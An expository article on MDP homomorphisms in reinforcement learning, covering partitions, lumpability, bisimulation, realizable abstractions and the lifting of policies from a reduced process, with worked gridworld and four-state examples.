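# MDP homomorphisms: many-to-one maps between decision processes and what they do to rewards and policies

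## Decision processes, partitions and the idea of a reduced model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of a problem in which each choice affects, partly by chance, the state in which the next one is made. An MDP homomorphism maps one MDP onto another, usually smaller one, called the image, and preserves the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. The map is generally many-to-one, so several states of the original correspond to a single state of the image. Anyone who finds the best way to act in the image can translate it into a best way to act in the original, at least for the reward that the map preserves.

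Smaller processes are useful because most methods for solving MDPs work poorly on large ones. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that models of real problems often contain a lot of redundancy, and that a method that finds it can work with fewer states. Finding redundancy also helps in reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, because what it learns in one situation applies to any other that is the same problem.

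### Markov decision processes

Ravindran's doctoral thesis, *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), sets out the theory at length. It defines a finite MDP as a tuple ⟨S, A, Ψ, P, R⟩, where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. Some actions may be unavailable in some states, so Ψ, a subset of S × A, lists the admissible state-action pairs. A_s is the set of actions admissible in state s, and it always contains at least one action. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action.

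A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, weights rewards by when they arrive, so a reward of 1 that arrives k steps from now counts as γ^k.

A policy π is a rule for acting. It gives each admissible pair a probability π(s, a) of choosing a in s, and in each state these probabilities sum to 1. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent (whoever or whatever makes the choices) starts in s and follows π from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

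V^π(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′) ]

The equation splits the value of a state into the reward for the next step and the discounted value of wherever that step leads.

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of every other policy, in every state at once. A finite MDP may have several optimal policies, but they all share one value function, V∗. The companion quantity Q∗(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards:

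Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) V∗(s′), where V∗(s) = maxₐ Q∗(s, a)

Although V∗ appears on both sides, we can find it by starting with zero everywhere and applying the two equations repeatedly. The values converge to the true ones because γ is below 1. After m rounds, they equal the highest expected return that any policy could achieve in m steps. A policy is optimal if, in each state, it takes an action with the highest Q∗.

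S, A, Ψ and P describe how a world works, and only R defines what counts as success in it. A goal in this setting is therefore a reward function, and the decision processes of two people with different goals in the same world differ only in R.

### A board with a mirror in it

Ravindran illustrates the idea of a reduced model with a gridworld, in which the state is the cell the agent occupies and the four actions are steps north, east, south and west. The goal G is in the north-east corner. Suppose that the grid is five cells by five and that a step into the outer wall leaves the agent where it was. The step that enters the goal gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the agent never leaves the goal. With γ = 0.9, a cell d steps from the goal then has V∗ = 0.9^(d−1), which is 1 at one step, 0.9 at two and 0.81 at three.

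Let A be the cell in the top row three steps west of the goal, and B the cell in the right-hand column three steps south of it. Going east from A leads to a cell two steps from the goal, and so does going north from B. Both moves have a Q∗ of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going north from A or east from B runs into a wall and leaves the agent in place, so both of these moves have a Q∗ of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

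The agreement comes from a symmetry of the board. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from south-west to north-east, while exchanging north with east and south with west, gives the same board with the same moves. If x counts eastward and y northward, the reflection swaps x and y. A step east from (x, y) arrives at (x + 1, y), and a step north from the mirrored cell (y, x) arrives at (y, x + 1), which is the mirror image of (x + 1, y). The goal lies on the diagonal, so the reflection leaves it in place and the rewards match as well.

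Folding the board along the diagonal therefore reduces its 25 cells to 15: ten pairs of mirrored cells and the five cells on the diagonal. The number of state-action pairs falls by exactly half, from 100 to 50, because mirrored moves, such as north and east, are equivalent even in a diagonal cell. A solution to the folded board also gives a solution to the full one. If the folded solution is "east" in the merged cell {A, B}, the agent goes east at A and north at B.

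### Maps and partitions

The fold is a surjection, a function from one set to another that reaches every element of the second set. Every cell of the folded board is the image of at least one cell of the full board, and most are the image of two.

Any function f on a set X divides X into blocks, with x and x′ in the same block when f(x) = f(x′). Being in the same block is an equivalence relation, meaning that it is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. The blocks form a partition of X, meaning that they do not overlap and together cover X. A surjection, an equivalence relation and a partition therefore describe the same thing, except that the surjection also names the blocks, and researchers switch freely between the three.

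One partition is coarser than a second if any two elements that share a block of the second also share a block of the first. The second is then finer than the first, or a refinement of it. On the five-by-five board, the partition into rows is coarser than the partition into single cells and finer than the partition with the whole board as its only block. The partitions into rows and into columns are not comparable, because neither is coarser than the other. The aim in reducing a model is to make the partition as coarse as possible while preserving certain properties of the original.

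Ravindran partitions the admissible pairs in Ψ as well as the states. On the mirrored board, one block of pairs is {(A, east), (B, north)} and another is {(A, north), (B, east)}. A partition of pairs then determines a partition of states. Ravindran adjusted the rule for this so that two states belong together if every block containing a pair from either state also contains a pair from the other. A and B meet this condition. The more traditional rule requires (A, east) to share a block with (B, east), (A, north) with (B, north), and so on for every action, so it would separate A and B.

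### From machines to decision processes

The idea of merging states without spoiling the dynamics is older than its use in MDPs. It goes back to the theory of finite-state machines, simple models of computing devices that read input symbols one at a time, change state with each symbol and produce an output that depends on the state. Hartmanis and Stearns (1966), in *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines*, gave the classic treatment. Write δ(s, σ) for the state that follows s on input σ, and O(s) for the output in s. A homomorphism from one machine to another is a surjection f on states that meets two conditions. The first is about transitions:

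f(δ(s, σ)) = δ′(f(s), σ)

A prime marks a function of the image. The first condition is that taking a step and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then taking a step. The second condition is that every state has the same output as its image: O′(f(s)) = O(s).

For example, a machine might count pulses from 0 to 3, then start again, and output whether the count is odd or even. Mapping 0 and 2 to one state and 1 and 3 to another gives a two-state machine with the same output. If the original machine instead signals when the count is 0, the transitions still match under the map, but the map is no longer a homomorphism because it merges 0 and 2, which now have different outputs.

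The corresponding condition on partitions is the substitution property, which requires that each input send any two states in the same block to states that share a block. Steinby (1973), in *On Pair Algebras and State-Information in Automata*, credits Hartmanis and Stearns with using such partitions to describe how a machine decomposes into smaller ones.

In 1960 Kemeny and Snell gave a probabilistic version of this condition, called lumpability, for Markov chains, which have random transitions but no choices. A chain is lumpable for a given partition if, for any two blocks, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving into the second. For example, if one state enters the two states of a block with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and its neighbour does so with probabilities 0.1 and 0.6, the two can still merge, because each enters the block with total probability 0.7. These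 common totals are the transition probabilities of the smaller chain.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to processes with choices. They require the totals to agree for each action separately, and they give an algorithm that finds the coarsest partition meeting this requirement. The algorithm starts from a partition that records the distinctions the user insists on. In a planning problem, this might have just two blocks, goal states and all other states; in an MDP, it separates states with different rewards. The algorithm then splits any block whose states have different probabilities of entering some other block, and repeats until no such block remains. They show that an exact solution of the resulting smaller MDP yields an exact solution of the original.

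Ravindran and Barto illustrate the method with a board on which every cell of the top row is a goal, all with the same reward. Suppose again that there are five rows. The algorithm can begin with two blocks, the top row and everything else. A step north reaches the goal from the second row but not from the rows below, so the second row splits off. The third row then splits off for the same reason, and after three splits each row is its own block. Steps east and west stay inside a row, so the algorithm never separates two cells in the same row. The reduced model is a column of five states.

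Dean and Givan's method cannot reduce the mirrored board, however, because it compares states action by action. East at A brings the agent closer to the goal, while east at B runs it into the wall, so the method treats the two cells as different even though the redundancy is obvious. Ravindran and Barto solved this problem by letting the names of the actions change from state to state, so that east at A can correspond to north at B. In his thesis, written under Barto at the University of Massachusetts, Ravindran builds the theory of MDP homomorphisms on this recoding of actions and identifies it as the source of the framework's power.

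All of these reductions depend on a choice about what to preserve. The counter could no longer be reduced to two states when the output changed. The column of five states doesn't record which column of the board the agent is in. This is harmless while every cell in the top row gives the same reward, but the reduction fails if only the top-left cell gives a reward. The first of the three requirements for an abstraction in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) is that it preserve near-optimal behaviour. This is sensible, but which behaviour is near-optimal depends on the reward.

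Ravindran opens his thesis with the example of a set of blocks on a table, each with a colour, a position and a label. If the goal is to obtain a green block, a model without the labels is good enough. If the goal is to obtain the block labelled B, the model needs the labels but not the colours. In his words, "the notion of sufficiency varies with the goal". Someone who has only the model without labels can solve it for the green block, but cannot tell from it that anyone could have asked for block B. A map that discards detail therefore keeps some goals and loses others, which raises the question of how anyone could tell from the smaller model alone which goals it keeps.

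## What makes a many-to-one map a homomorphism

A homomorphism of MDPs must satisfy the same two conditions as a homomorphism of machines, with rewards in place of outputs. But transitions are now random, and the map may change the names of the actions along with the states.

Let M = ⟨S, A, Ψ, P, R⟩ be the original process and M′ = ⟨S′, A′, Ψ′, P′, R′⟩ the image. Ravindran defines an MDP homomorphism from M to M′ as a state map together with a family of action maps. The state map f is a surjection from S to S′. Each state s has its own action map g_s, a surjection from A_s, the actions admissible in s, to the actions admissible in f(s). The homomorphism sends the pair (s, a) to the pair (f(s), g_s(a)), and it must satisfy two conditions for all states s and t and every action a in A_s:

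P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = T(s, a, [t])

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

Here [t] is the block of t, the set of states with the same image as t. The block transition probability T(s, a, [t]) is the sum of P(s, a, t′) over every t′ in that block.

The left-hand sides depend only on the image of (s, a). Two state-action pairs with the same image must therefore have the same expected reward and the same total probability of leading to each block. They can differ in how that probability is distributed among the states within a block, as in lumpability.

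Each action map g_s must be a surjection onto the actions admissible in f(s), so that the agent can carry out any of those actions from whichever state of the block it occupies. Otherwise the image could include an action that only some of the merged states allow, and a plan that used it would fail in the others.

The discount factor appears in neither condition, so a map that is a homomorphism at γ = 0.9 is also one at γ = 0.5. Ravindran proves that, in either case, state-action pairs with the same image have the same Q∗ value.

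### Four states into three

Ravindran illustrates the definition with a process of four states and two actions, both admissible in every state, giving eight state-action pairs. Each pair's reward is the expected value if the agent received 1 whenever it entered s₄ from s₂ or s₃.

| Pair | Reward | to s₁ | to s₂ | to s₃ | to s₄ | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s₁, a₁) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | (σ₁, α₁) |
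| (s₁, a₂) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | (σ₁, α₁) |
| (s₂, a₁) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | (σ₂, α₂) |
| (s₂, a₂) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | (σ₂, α₁) |
| (s₃, a₁) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | (σ₂, α₁) |
| (s₃, a₂) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | (σ₂, α₂) |
| (s₄, a₁) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (σ₃, α₁) |
| (s₄, a₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (σ₃, α₁) |

The last column gives the homomorphism. The state map sends s₁ to σ₁, both s₂ and s₃ to σ₂, and s₄ to σ₃. The action maps of s₂ and s₃ are opposites, with a₁ mapping to α₂ in s₂ and to α₁ in s₃. The image has three states and four state-action pairs.

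| Pair | Reward | to σ₁ | to σ₂ | to σ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (σ₁, α₁) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (σ₂, α₁) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (σ₂, α₂) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (σ₃, α₁) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can check the map by comparing each row of the image with the rows that map to it. The pairs (s₂, a₁) and (s₃, a₂) both have reward 0.8, return to s₁ with probability 0.2 and reach s₄ with probability 0.8, which matches (σ₂, α₂). From s₁, a₁ is more likely to lead to s₂ and a₂ to s₃, but the map merges s₂ and s₃ into one block, and each action enters that block with total probability 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

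Suppose instead that one action map g had to serve every state. If g sends a₁ and a₂ to different actions, s₂ and s₃ cannot merge, because a₁ earns 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. If g sends both to the same action, the pairs (s₂, a₁) and (s₂, a₂) share an image although their rewards differ, which breaks the reward condition. No other states can merge either. Both s₁ and s₄ have zero rewards, but the agent always leaves s₁ for s₂ or s₃ and never leaves s₄. So a fixed set of actions leaves all four states separate, and Ravindran notes that Dean and Givan's method can't reduce this process.

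Only σ₂ offers a choice of action in the image. With γ = 0.9, Q∗ in σ₂ is about 0.955 for α₂ and 0.819 for α₁, so the agent should take a₁ in s₂ and a₂ in s₃.

The reduction merges a₁ and a₂ in s₁ into a single action. This makes no difference under the rewards in the table, but it would matter to someone who wanted the agent to visit s₂ and avoid s₃, because the choice between a₁ and a₂ is missing from the three-state process.

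### Partitions and the quotient process

The example gave the image in advance. When constructing one, it is easier to work with a partition B of the state-action pairs. B determines a partition of the states, written B|S, by Ravindran's rule that two states merge if they occur in exactly the same blocks of B.

Ravindran calls B reward respecting if any two state-action pairs in the same block have the same expected reward. B has the stochastic substitution property (SSP) if any two pairs in the same block have the same probability of entering each block of B|S. SSP extends Hartmanis and Stearns's substitution property from deterministic to probabilistic transitions.

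Every homomorphism induces a reward-respecting SSP partition. Conversely, from any such partition B we can build an image, the quotient process M/B. Its states are the blocks of B|S, and each state has one action for every block of B that contains a state-action pair with one of its merged states. Each new state-action pair has the reward and transition probabilities shared by the pairs in its block.

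If a partition B is reward respecting and has the SSP, the homomorphism onto its quotient induces either B itself or a refinement of it. For an example of a refinement, let u be a state with a single action x, and v a state with two actions, x and y. All three state-action pairs lead to u, and the reward is 0 for x and 1 for y. The partition with blocks {(u, x), (v, x)} and {(v, y)} is reward respecting and has the SSP. But u and v do not merge, because only v has a pair in {(v, y)}. A homomorphism can give two pairs the same image only if it merges their states, so the quotient has three pairs although the partition has two blocks.

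Every finite MDP has exactly one coarsest reward-respecting SSP partition. Ravindran proves that the quotient by this partition is a minimal image, meaning no further homomorphism can shrink it.

### Refining until nothing needs to split

Dean and Givan's splitting method for states also works for state-action pairs. It starts with a reward-respecting partition of the pairs and splits blocks until the partition has the stochastic substitution property (SSP).

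In the four-state process, grouping the pairs by reward gives three blocks:

- b₁ = {(s₂, a₁), (s₃, a₂)}, with reward 0.8
- b₂ = {(s₂, a₂), (s₃, a₁)}, with reward 0.2
- b₃ = {(s₁, a₁), (s₁, a₂), (s₄, a₁), (s₄, a₂)}, with reward 0

States s₂ and s₃ each occur only in b₁ and b₂, while s₁ and s₄ each occur only in b₃. The state partition is therefore {s₁, s₄} and {s₂, s₃}.

Every pair in b₁ and b₂ leads to {s₁, s₄} with probability 1, so neither block needs to split yet. In b₃, the pairs of s₁ lead to {s₂, s₃} with probability 1 and the pairs of s₄ lead to it with probability 0, so the algorithm splits b₃ into {(s₁, a₁), (s₁, a₂)} and {(s₄, a₁), (s₄, a₂)}.

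This separates s₁ from s₄ in the state partition, so b₁ and b₂ must be checked again. Both pairs in b₁ enter {s₁} with probability 0.2 and {s₄} with probability 0.8. For both pairs in b₂, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The two pairs of s₁ still enter {s₂, s₃} with certainty, and those of s₄ still return to s₄. No block needs further splitting, which leaves four blocks of pairs and three of states. The quotient is the same as the image in the second table except for the names.

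The algorithm's result depends on the starting partition. If every pair starts in its own block, the partition already meets both requirements, and the algorithm returns the original process. Grouping pairs by reward alone gives the coarsest starting partition that respects the rewards, and from there the algorithm reaches the coarsest valid partition. Ravindran gives the running time as linear in the number of state-action pairs and quadratic in the number of blocks in the final partition.

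### When there are too many states to list

A running time linear in the number of pairs helps only if someone can list the pairs. People usually describe a large process by features, such as a robot's position, its battery level and what it is carrying. Thirty true-or-false features give over a billion states, although a description of how each feature changes may fit on a page. The refinement algorithm takes time exponential in the length of that description.

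Probably no algorithm can find the smallest model quickly in every case. Ravindran describes the problem as NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as satisfiability and many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. We can turn any formula into an MDP by treating each assignment as a state. The only action leaves the state unchanged and earns 1 if the formula is true there and 0 if it is false. The minimal image has one state if the formula has the same truth value everywhere, and two otherwise. To decide whether the formula is satisfiable, we first test it on a single assignment. If it is true there, it is satisfiable. If it is false there, it is satisfiable exactly when the minimal image has two states. A fast way of finding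 minimal images for MDPs described by formulas would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto avoid the problem by searching only simple projections, a much smaller class of maps that keep some features and drop the others. The search starts by keeping every feature the reward depends on. It then adds every feature that influences how the kept features change, and repeats this step until there are none left to add. This takes time polynomial in the number of features.

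Suppose a robot earns a reward for bringing a parcel to an office. The reward depends on the robot's room and whether it has the parcel, and no other feature affects how these two change, so the procedure drops the weather. If rain made the corridors slippery, the weather would affect which room the robot reaches next, and the procedure would have to keep it.

Simple projections miss many possible reductions. On the mirrored board, the features are the two coordinates and the reward depends on both, so the procedure keeps both, even though the fold removes half of the pairs. Ravindran and Barto warn that searching through more general maps leads to a combinatorial explosion unless prior knowledge of the problem constrains the search.

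### Bisimulation

Much of the literature instead uses bisimulation, which computer scientists developed to define when two concurrent programs behave alike. A homomorphism is a function from one process to another, whereas a bisimulation is a relation between the states of two processes, so a state in one may be related to several states in the other.

In the version for MDPs, both processes have the same actions, and every action is admissible in every state. Each state must have at least one partner in the other process. States connected by chains of partners form a block in each process, so every block in one process has a counterpart in the other. Under each action, partners must earn the same reward and have the same probability of entering corresponding blocks.

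One machine repeatedly counts pulses from 0 to 3, and another repeatedly counts them from 0 to 5. Each earns a reward of 1 when its count is odd. Neither process is a homomorphic image of the other. The first has too few states to map onto the second, and the second can't map onto the first because six pulses return the second to its starting count but leave the first at a different one. Yet a bisimulation relates every even count in one to every even count in the other, and likewise for odd counts.

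Both machines also map onto a two-state machine that alternates between even and odd. Ravindran proves that a stochastic bisimulation exists between two processes if and only if some third process is an image of both under state maps that leave the actions unchanged. If f and f′ are maps onto a common image, relating s to s′ whenever f(s) = f′(s′) gives a bisimulation. Conversely, given a bisimulation, grouping states linked by chains of related pairs gives a reward-respecting SSP partition, and its quotient is the common image.

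A relation therefore has no advantage over a function for shrinking a model. Bisimulations and homomorphisms, as people ordinarily use them, differ in how they treat actions. In the four-state process, no bisimulation relates s₂ to s₃, because a₁ earns different rewards in the two states, but a homomorphism merges them. Ravindran adds that the equivalence extends to full homomorphisms if the bisimulation relates state-action pairs instead of states.

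### Equal values and equal policies

Someone who only wants to act well for one reward might merge far more state-action pairs. Ravindran considers grouping pairs with the same Q∗, and also grouping pairs that some optimal policy chooses with the same probability.

Two states can have equal values without behaving similarly. Let p be a state whose only action earns 0.9 and ends the process. Let q be a state whose only action earns 0 and leads to a state where the agent earns 1 and the process ends. With γ = 0.9, both p and q are worth 0.9, but no homomorphism can merge them because their immediate rewards differ. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) point out in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* that differences in present and future rewards can cancel in the total. In this example, the values are equal only at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8, q is worth 0.8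 and p is still worth 0.9.

Requiring equal policies is an even weaker condition than requiring equal values. On the mirrored board, east is the only best move both in the top-left corner, four steps from the goal, and at A, three steps from the goal. Grouping by policy therefore puts these two moves together, while grouping by value separates them because the corner is worth 0.729 and A is worth 0.81.

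State-action pairs with equal Q∗ are not always equivalent under the policy criterion, although Ravindran claims they are. Going north from A and going east from the corner both have a Q∗ of 0.729, but every optimal policy always goes east from the corner and never goes north from A. The claim fails because the best action in a poor state can have the same Q∗ as a suboptimal action in a better state.

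In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman built a hierarchy of several criteria for merging states. The table lists the criteria from strictest to loosest, each with two states that it would merge but the criterion above it would not.

| What merged states must share | Two states that pass here but fail the row above |
|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the probability of entering each block (model irrelevance) | |
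| For every action, Q^π, the value of taking it and then following π, under every policy π that treats merged states alike | p and q, with γ = 0.9 |
| For every action, Q∗ | One leads to a state where a wrong action forfeits a reward of 1, the other to a state where every action earns 1 |
| A best action and its value | The best action is worth 1 in both; the alternative is worth 0.5 in one and 0 in the other |
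| A best action | The top-left corner and A |

Zhang and colleagues prove that model irrelevance is equivalent to a homomorphism that maps states but leaves actions unchanged. Homomorphisms that also map actions do not fit on the ladder, because every criterion there compares states action by action. For example, the only best move is east at A and north at B, so even the loosest criterion keeps the two states separate, while the fold merges them.

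Merging states that share only a best action can also lead to suboptimal choices. Suppose that u and w have one action each, which ends the process and earns 1 in u and 0 in w. They trivially share a best action. If a model merges them with equal weight, the merged state has a value of 0.5. An agent in an earlier state that can go either to u or to a state worth 0.6 should go to u, but the other state has the higher value in the merged model. This can't happen if merged states also share the value of the best action, because averaging then leaves that value unchanged and cannot raise the value of a worse action above it.

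Merging states by value or policy is difficult in practice because we usually need to solve the process before we know which states qualify. Some methods estimate the partition and refine it as they learn. Ravindran argues for homomorphisms on the grounds that designers seldom start with no knowledge. They often know that a problem has a symmetry or that some feature is irrelevant, and they can use this before computing any values.

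### A looser relation: realizable abstractions

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, object that homomorphisms capture little beyond symmetries and projections onto features. They propose a relation that maps states but not actions. An action of the small process instead stands for an option, a policy that the agent follows until a stopping rule applies. Here the option starts when the agent enters a block and stops when it leaves.

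For each abstract action, the small process specifies a reward and a probability of reaching each neighbouring block, discounted by the time it takes. The abstraction is perfectly realizable if, for every abstract action, some option achieves at least these values from every state through which the agent can enter the block. The specified values may also depend on the block the agent came from, since this affects where it enters.

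A small process that predicted nothing good from any action would pass this test, so Cipollone and colleagues add a second requirement, admissibility. For every option, there must be an abstract action with a predicted outcome at least as good. If both requirements hold exactly, an optimal policy for the small process gives an optimal policy for the original from its starting states.

They claim that homomorphisms are strictly less expressive, because every homomorphism is such an abstraction but the converse is false. Their counterexample to the converse is a chain of three states. The agent starts in s₀, moves to s₁ and then to s₂, where it stays and earns 1 at every step. The abstraction merges s₀ and s₁. No homomorphism can merge them, because s₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1, while s₀ leads there with probability 0. But suppose the merged state leads to s₂ with probability γ/(1 + γ)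 at each step and otherwise stays put. The discounted probability of reaching s₂ is then γ², the same as from s₀ in the original chain, where s₂ is two steps away.

The abstraction gives the correct value only for states where the agent enters the block, whereas a homomorphism does so for every state. At γ = 0.9, the merged state has value 8.1, which is correct for s₀, but s₁ has value 9. The small process's transition probabilities, about 0.47 for moving on and 0.53 for staying, also depend on the discount factor, so a different γ requires a different model.

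The proof that every homomorphism qualifies has a gap because it assumes that an option takes the same action throughout a block, while the definition of admissibility also covers options that switch actions. Let u and v be two states with the same two actions. "Work" earns 1 and moves the agent from either state to the other, and "leave" earns 0 and takes it out of the block for good. Merging u and v is a homomorphism. With γ = 0.9, an option that enters at u, works once and leaves from v collects 1 and has a discounted probability of leaving of 0.81. Abstract "work" earns a discounted total of 10 but never leaves, and abstract "leave" has a discounted probability of leaving of 0.9 but earns nothing. Neither matches both the option's reward and its probability of leaving, so the abstraction is not admissible as defined. The three-state chain still shows that their relation permits reductions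 that homomorphisms forbid, but showing that it permits every homomorphism requires a narrower class of options or a weaker form of admissibility.

Cipollone and colleagues also treat homomorphisms and bisimulations as equally expressive, citing Ravindran's theorem. But that theorem covers only maps that leave actions unchanged. The four-state process shows that it does not extend to state bisimulations when the action maps vary.

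### Separating the two maps

Zhang and colleagues give the most general of these accounts, and it pulls apart the two things that an MDP homomorphism does at once. They describe a process as a coalgebra: a set of states X and a function that assigns to each state its behaviour over one step. For an environment, this behaviour consists of an observation, which may include a reward, and a probability distribution over next states for each action. A homomorphism between two such systems is a function f on states that commutes with the one-step behaviour, just as in the theory of finite-state machines. If t_X and t_Y are the transition probabilities of the two systems, it must satisfy

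t_Y(y′ | f(x), a) = Σ t_X(x′ | x, a), summed over all x′ with f(x′) = y′

and x and f(x) must produce the same observation. The same action a appears on both sides, so a coalgebra homomorphism can merge states but cannot rename actions. Zhang and colleagues assign the renaming to a separate operation, an adapter that changes which actions a system accepts and leaves its states alone. The adapter may consult the current observation, and when the observation is the full state it can translate actions differently in every state. On their account, an MDP homomorphism combines such an adapter with an ordinary merger of states.

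In the four-state process, the adapter swaps the names of a₁ and a₂ in s₃ and changes nothing else. There are still four states and eight state-action pairs, but s₂ and s₃ now have the same rewards and transitions under the same action names, so an ordinary bisimulation relates them. Merging them leaves three states and six pairs. Ravindran's action maps also merge the duplicate actions in s₁ and in s₄, leaving four pairs.

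The order of the two operations matters. The adapter has to observe whether the agent is in s₂ or s₃ to determine when to swap. A coalgebra homomorphism preserves observations, so it can merge the two states only after we remove their identity from the system's output. The three-state process therefore lacks the information needed to turn α₂ back into a₁ or a₂, so anyone acting on its solution must still be able to observe the original state.

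## Carrying a policy back to the original process

An agent that knows the maps f and g_s can use a policy for the image in the original process. In state s, it computes f(s), chooses an abstract action using that policy, and then takes an action in A_s that g_s maps to it. Ravindran first shows that the map preserves optimal values, and then proves that this procedure turns an optimal policy for the image into an optimal policy for the original.

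### Why the optimal values agree

For every admissible state-action pair (s, a), Q∗(s, a) in the original process equals Q′∗(f(s), g_s(a)) in the image. Ravindran proves this by induction on the number of steps the agent has left, adapting an argument that Givan and colleagues published for bisimulations in 2003.

Let Qₘ(s, a) be the highest expected return from taking a in s when m steps remain, including this one, and let Vₘ(s) be the largest Qₘ(s, a) over the actions in A_s. With no steps left there is nothing to earn, so V₀ is zero in every state of both processes. After that,

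Qₘ₊₁(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₜ P(s, a, t) Vₘ(t)

Suppose that Vₘ(t) = V′ₘ(f(t)) for every state t. All the states in a block then have the same Vₘ, so we can add the probabilities within each block before multiplying by the value. This replaces the sum over states with a sum over blocks, in which each block contributes T(s, a, [t]) V′ₘ(f(t)). By the two conditions on a homomorphism, T(s, a, [t]) equals P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) and R(s, a) equals R′(f(s), g_s(a)). Substituting both gives the formula for Q′ₘ₊₁(f(s), g_s(a)).

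To complete the induction, we take the maximum over actions. Since g_s maps onto the actions admissible in f(s), both maxima are over the same set of values, so Vₘ₊₁(s) = V′ₘ₊₁(f(s)). As m grows, Qₘ and Q′ₘ converge to Q∗ and Q′∗, so Q∗(s, a) = Q′∗(f(s), g_s(a)). The argument uses the same γ on both sides, so solving the image requires the original's discount factor.

### The lifted policy

Several original actions may have the same abstract action as their image, so a policy π′ for the image does not by itself determine what to do in the original. Ravindran divides the probability evenly. The lifted policy π is

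π(s, a) = π′(f(s), g_s(a)) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of actions in A_s that have the same image as a, including a itself. The division can differ between merged states. If an abstract action with probability 1 corresponds to two actions in one state and to a single action in another, the lifted policy takes each of the two with probability 0.5 and the single one with probability 1.

Now let π′ be optimal. In each image state, it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q′∗, so the lifted policy takes only actions whose images have the highest Q′∗. An original action and its image have the same optimal value, so these actions also have the highest Q∗ in the original state s. The lifted policy is therefore optimal.

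In the four-state process of the previous section, s₂ and s₃ merge into σ₂, and s₁ becomes σ₁. The best action in σ₂ is α₂, which earns 0.8 and returns to σ₁ with probability 0.2. Otherwise it leads to σ₃, where there is nothing more to earn. From σ₁ the agent always moves to σ₂ and earns nothing on the way. With γ = 0.9, therefore,

V′∗(σ₂) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V′∗(σ₁) and V′∗(σ₁) = 0.9 × V′∗(σ₂)

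Substituting the second equation into the first gives V′∗(σ₂) = 0.8 / 0.838, or about 0.955, and V′∗(σ₁) is about 0.859. The lifted policy takes a₁ in s₂ and a₂ in s₃, because those actions map to α₂. In s₁ both actions map to α₁, so the policy takes each with probability 0.5.

We can check this in the original process. In s₂, a₁ has value 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.859, or 0.955, and a₂ has value 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.859, or 0.819. In s₃ these values are swapped. Both actions in s₁ lead to a state with value 0.955, so each action has value 0.9 × 0.955, or 0.859.

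### Policies that are not optimal

A program that learns by trial and error mostly uses policies that are not yet optimal, and it has to evaluate them to improve them. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient*, proved that in a finite process every policy π′ of the image has the same value as its lift π: V^π(s) = V^π′(f(s)). Their proof uses the same induction, with an average over actions in place of the maximum. Actions with the same image have the same value at every stage, so the average depends only on the total probability that π gives to each group of such actions. Lifting makes that total equal to the probability that π′ gives to the corresponding abstract action.

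Any policy whose totals match π′ therefore has the same value, however it splits them, and Ravindran says he splits them evenly only to make the lift unique. In s₁ the agent could always take a₁, always take a₂ or toss a coin, and the value would still be 0.859, although the choice affects how often it visits s₂ rather than s₃.

Every policy of the image has at least one lift, but many policies of the original process are not lifts. In the four-state process, "always take a₁" is not a lift, because a₁ maps to α₂ in s₂ and to α₁ in s₃, and a policy of the image has to treat the two states alike. The table compares it with two lifted policies.

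| Policy | Value in s₁ | Value in s₂ | Value in s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift of "always α₂ in σ₂" (optimal) | 0.859 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Lift of "α₂ with probability 0.8, α₁ with probability 0.2 in σ₂" | 0.826 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Always a₁ | 0.826 | 0.949 | 0.795 |

The mixed policy has the same value as "always a₁" from s₁, because taking a₁ there leads to s₂ with probability 0.8 and s₃ with probability 0.2. But neither it nor any other policy of the image can match the values of "always a₁" at both s₂ and s₃, because the image has only one value for the two states.

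Even an optimal policy may have no counterpart in the image. On the mirrored board, the cell two steps west and one step south of the goal has its mirror image one step west and two steps south of the goal. East and north are both best moves in either cell. A policy that goes east in both is optimal, but east in one cell corresponds to north in the other, so no policy of the folded board lifts to it. The image always provides at least one optimal policy, which is enough for someone who only needs one, but it may not be able to represent a policy already in use that someone wants to evaluate.

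### Equal values are not enough

The induction uses both conditions on a homomorphism. Ravindran, again citing Givan and colleagues, says that in many cases a small process's policy would not carry over to the original process if the small process only had the right optimal value for every state.

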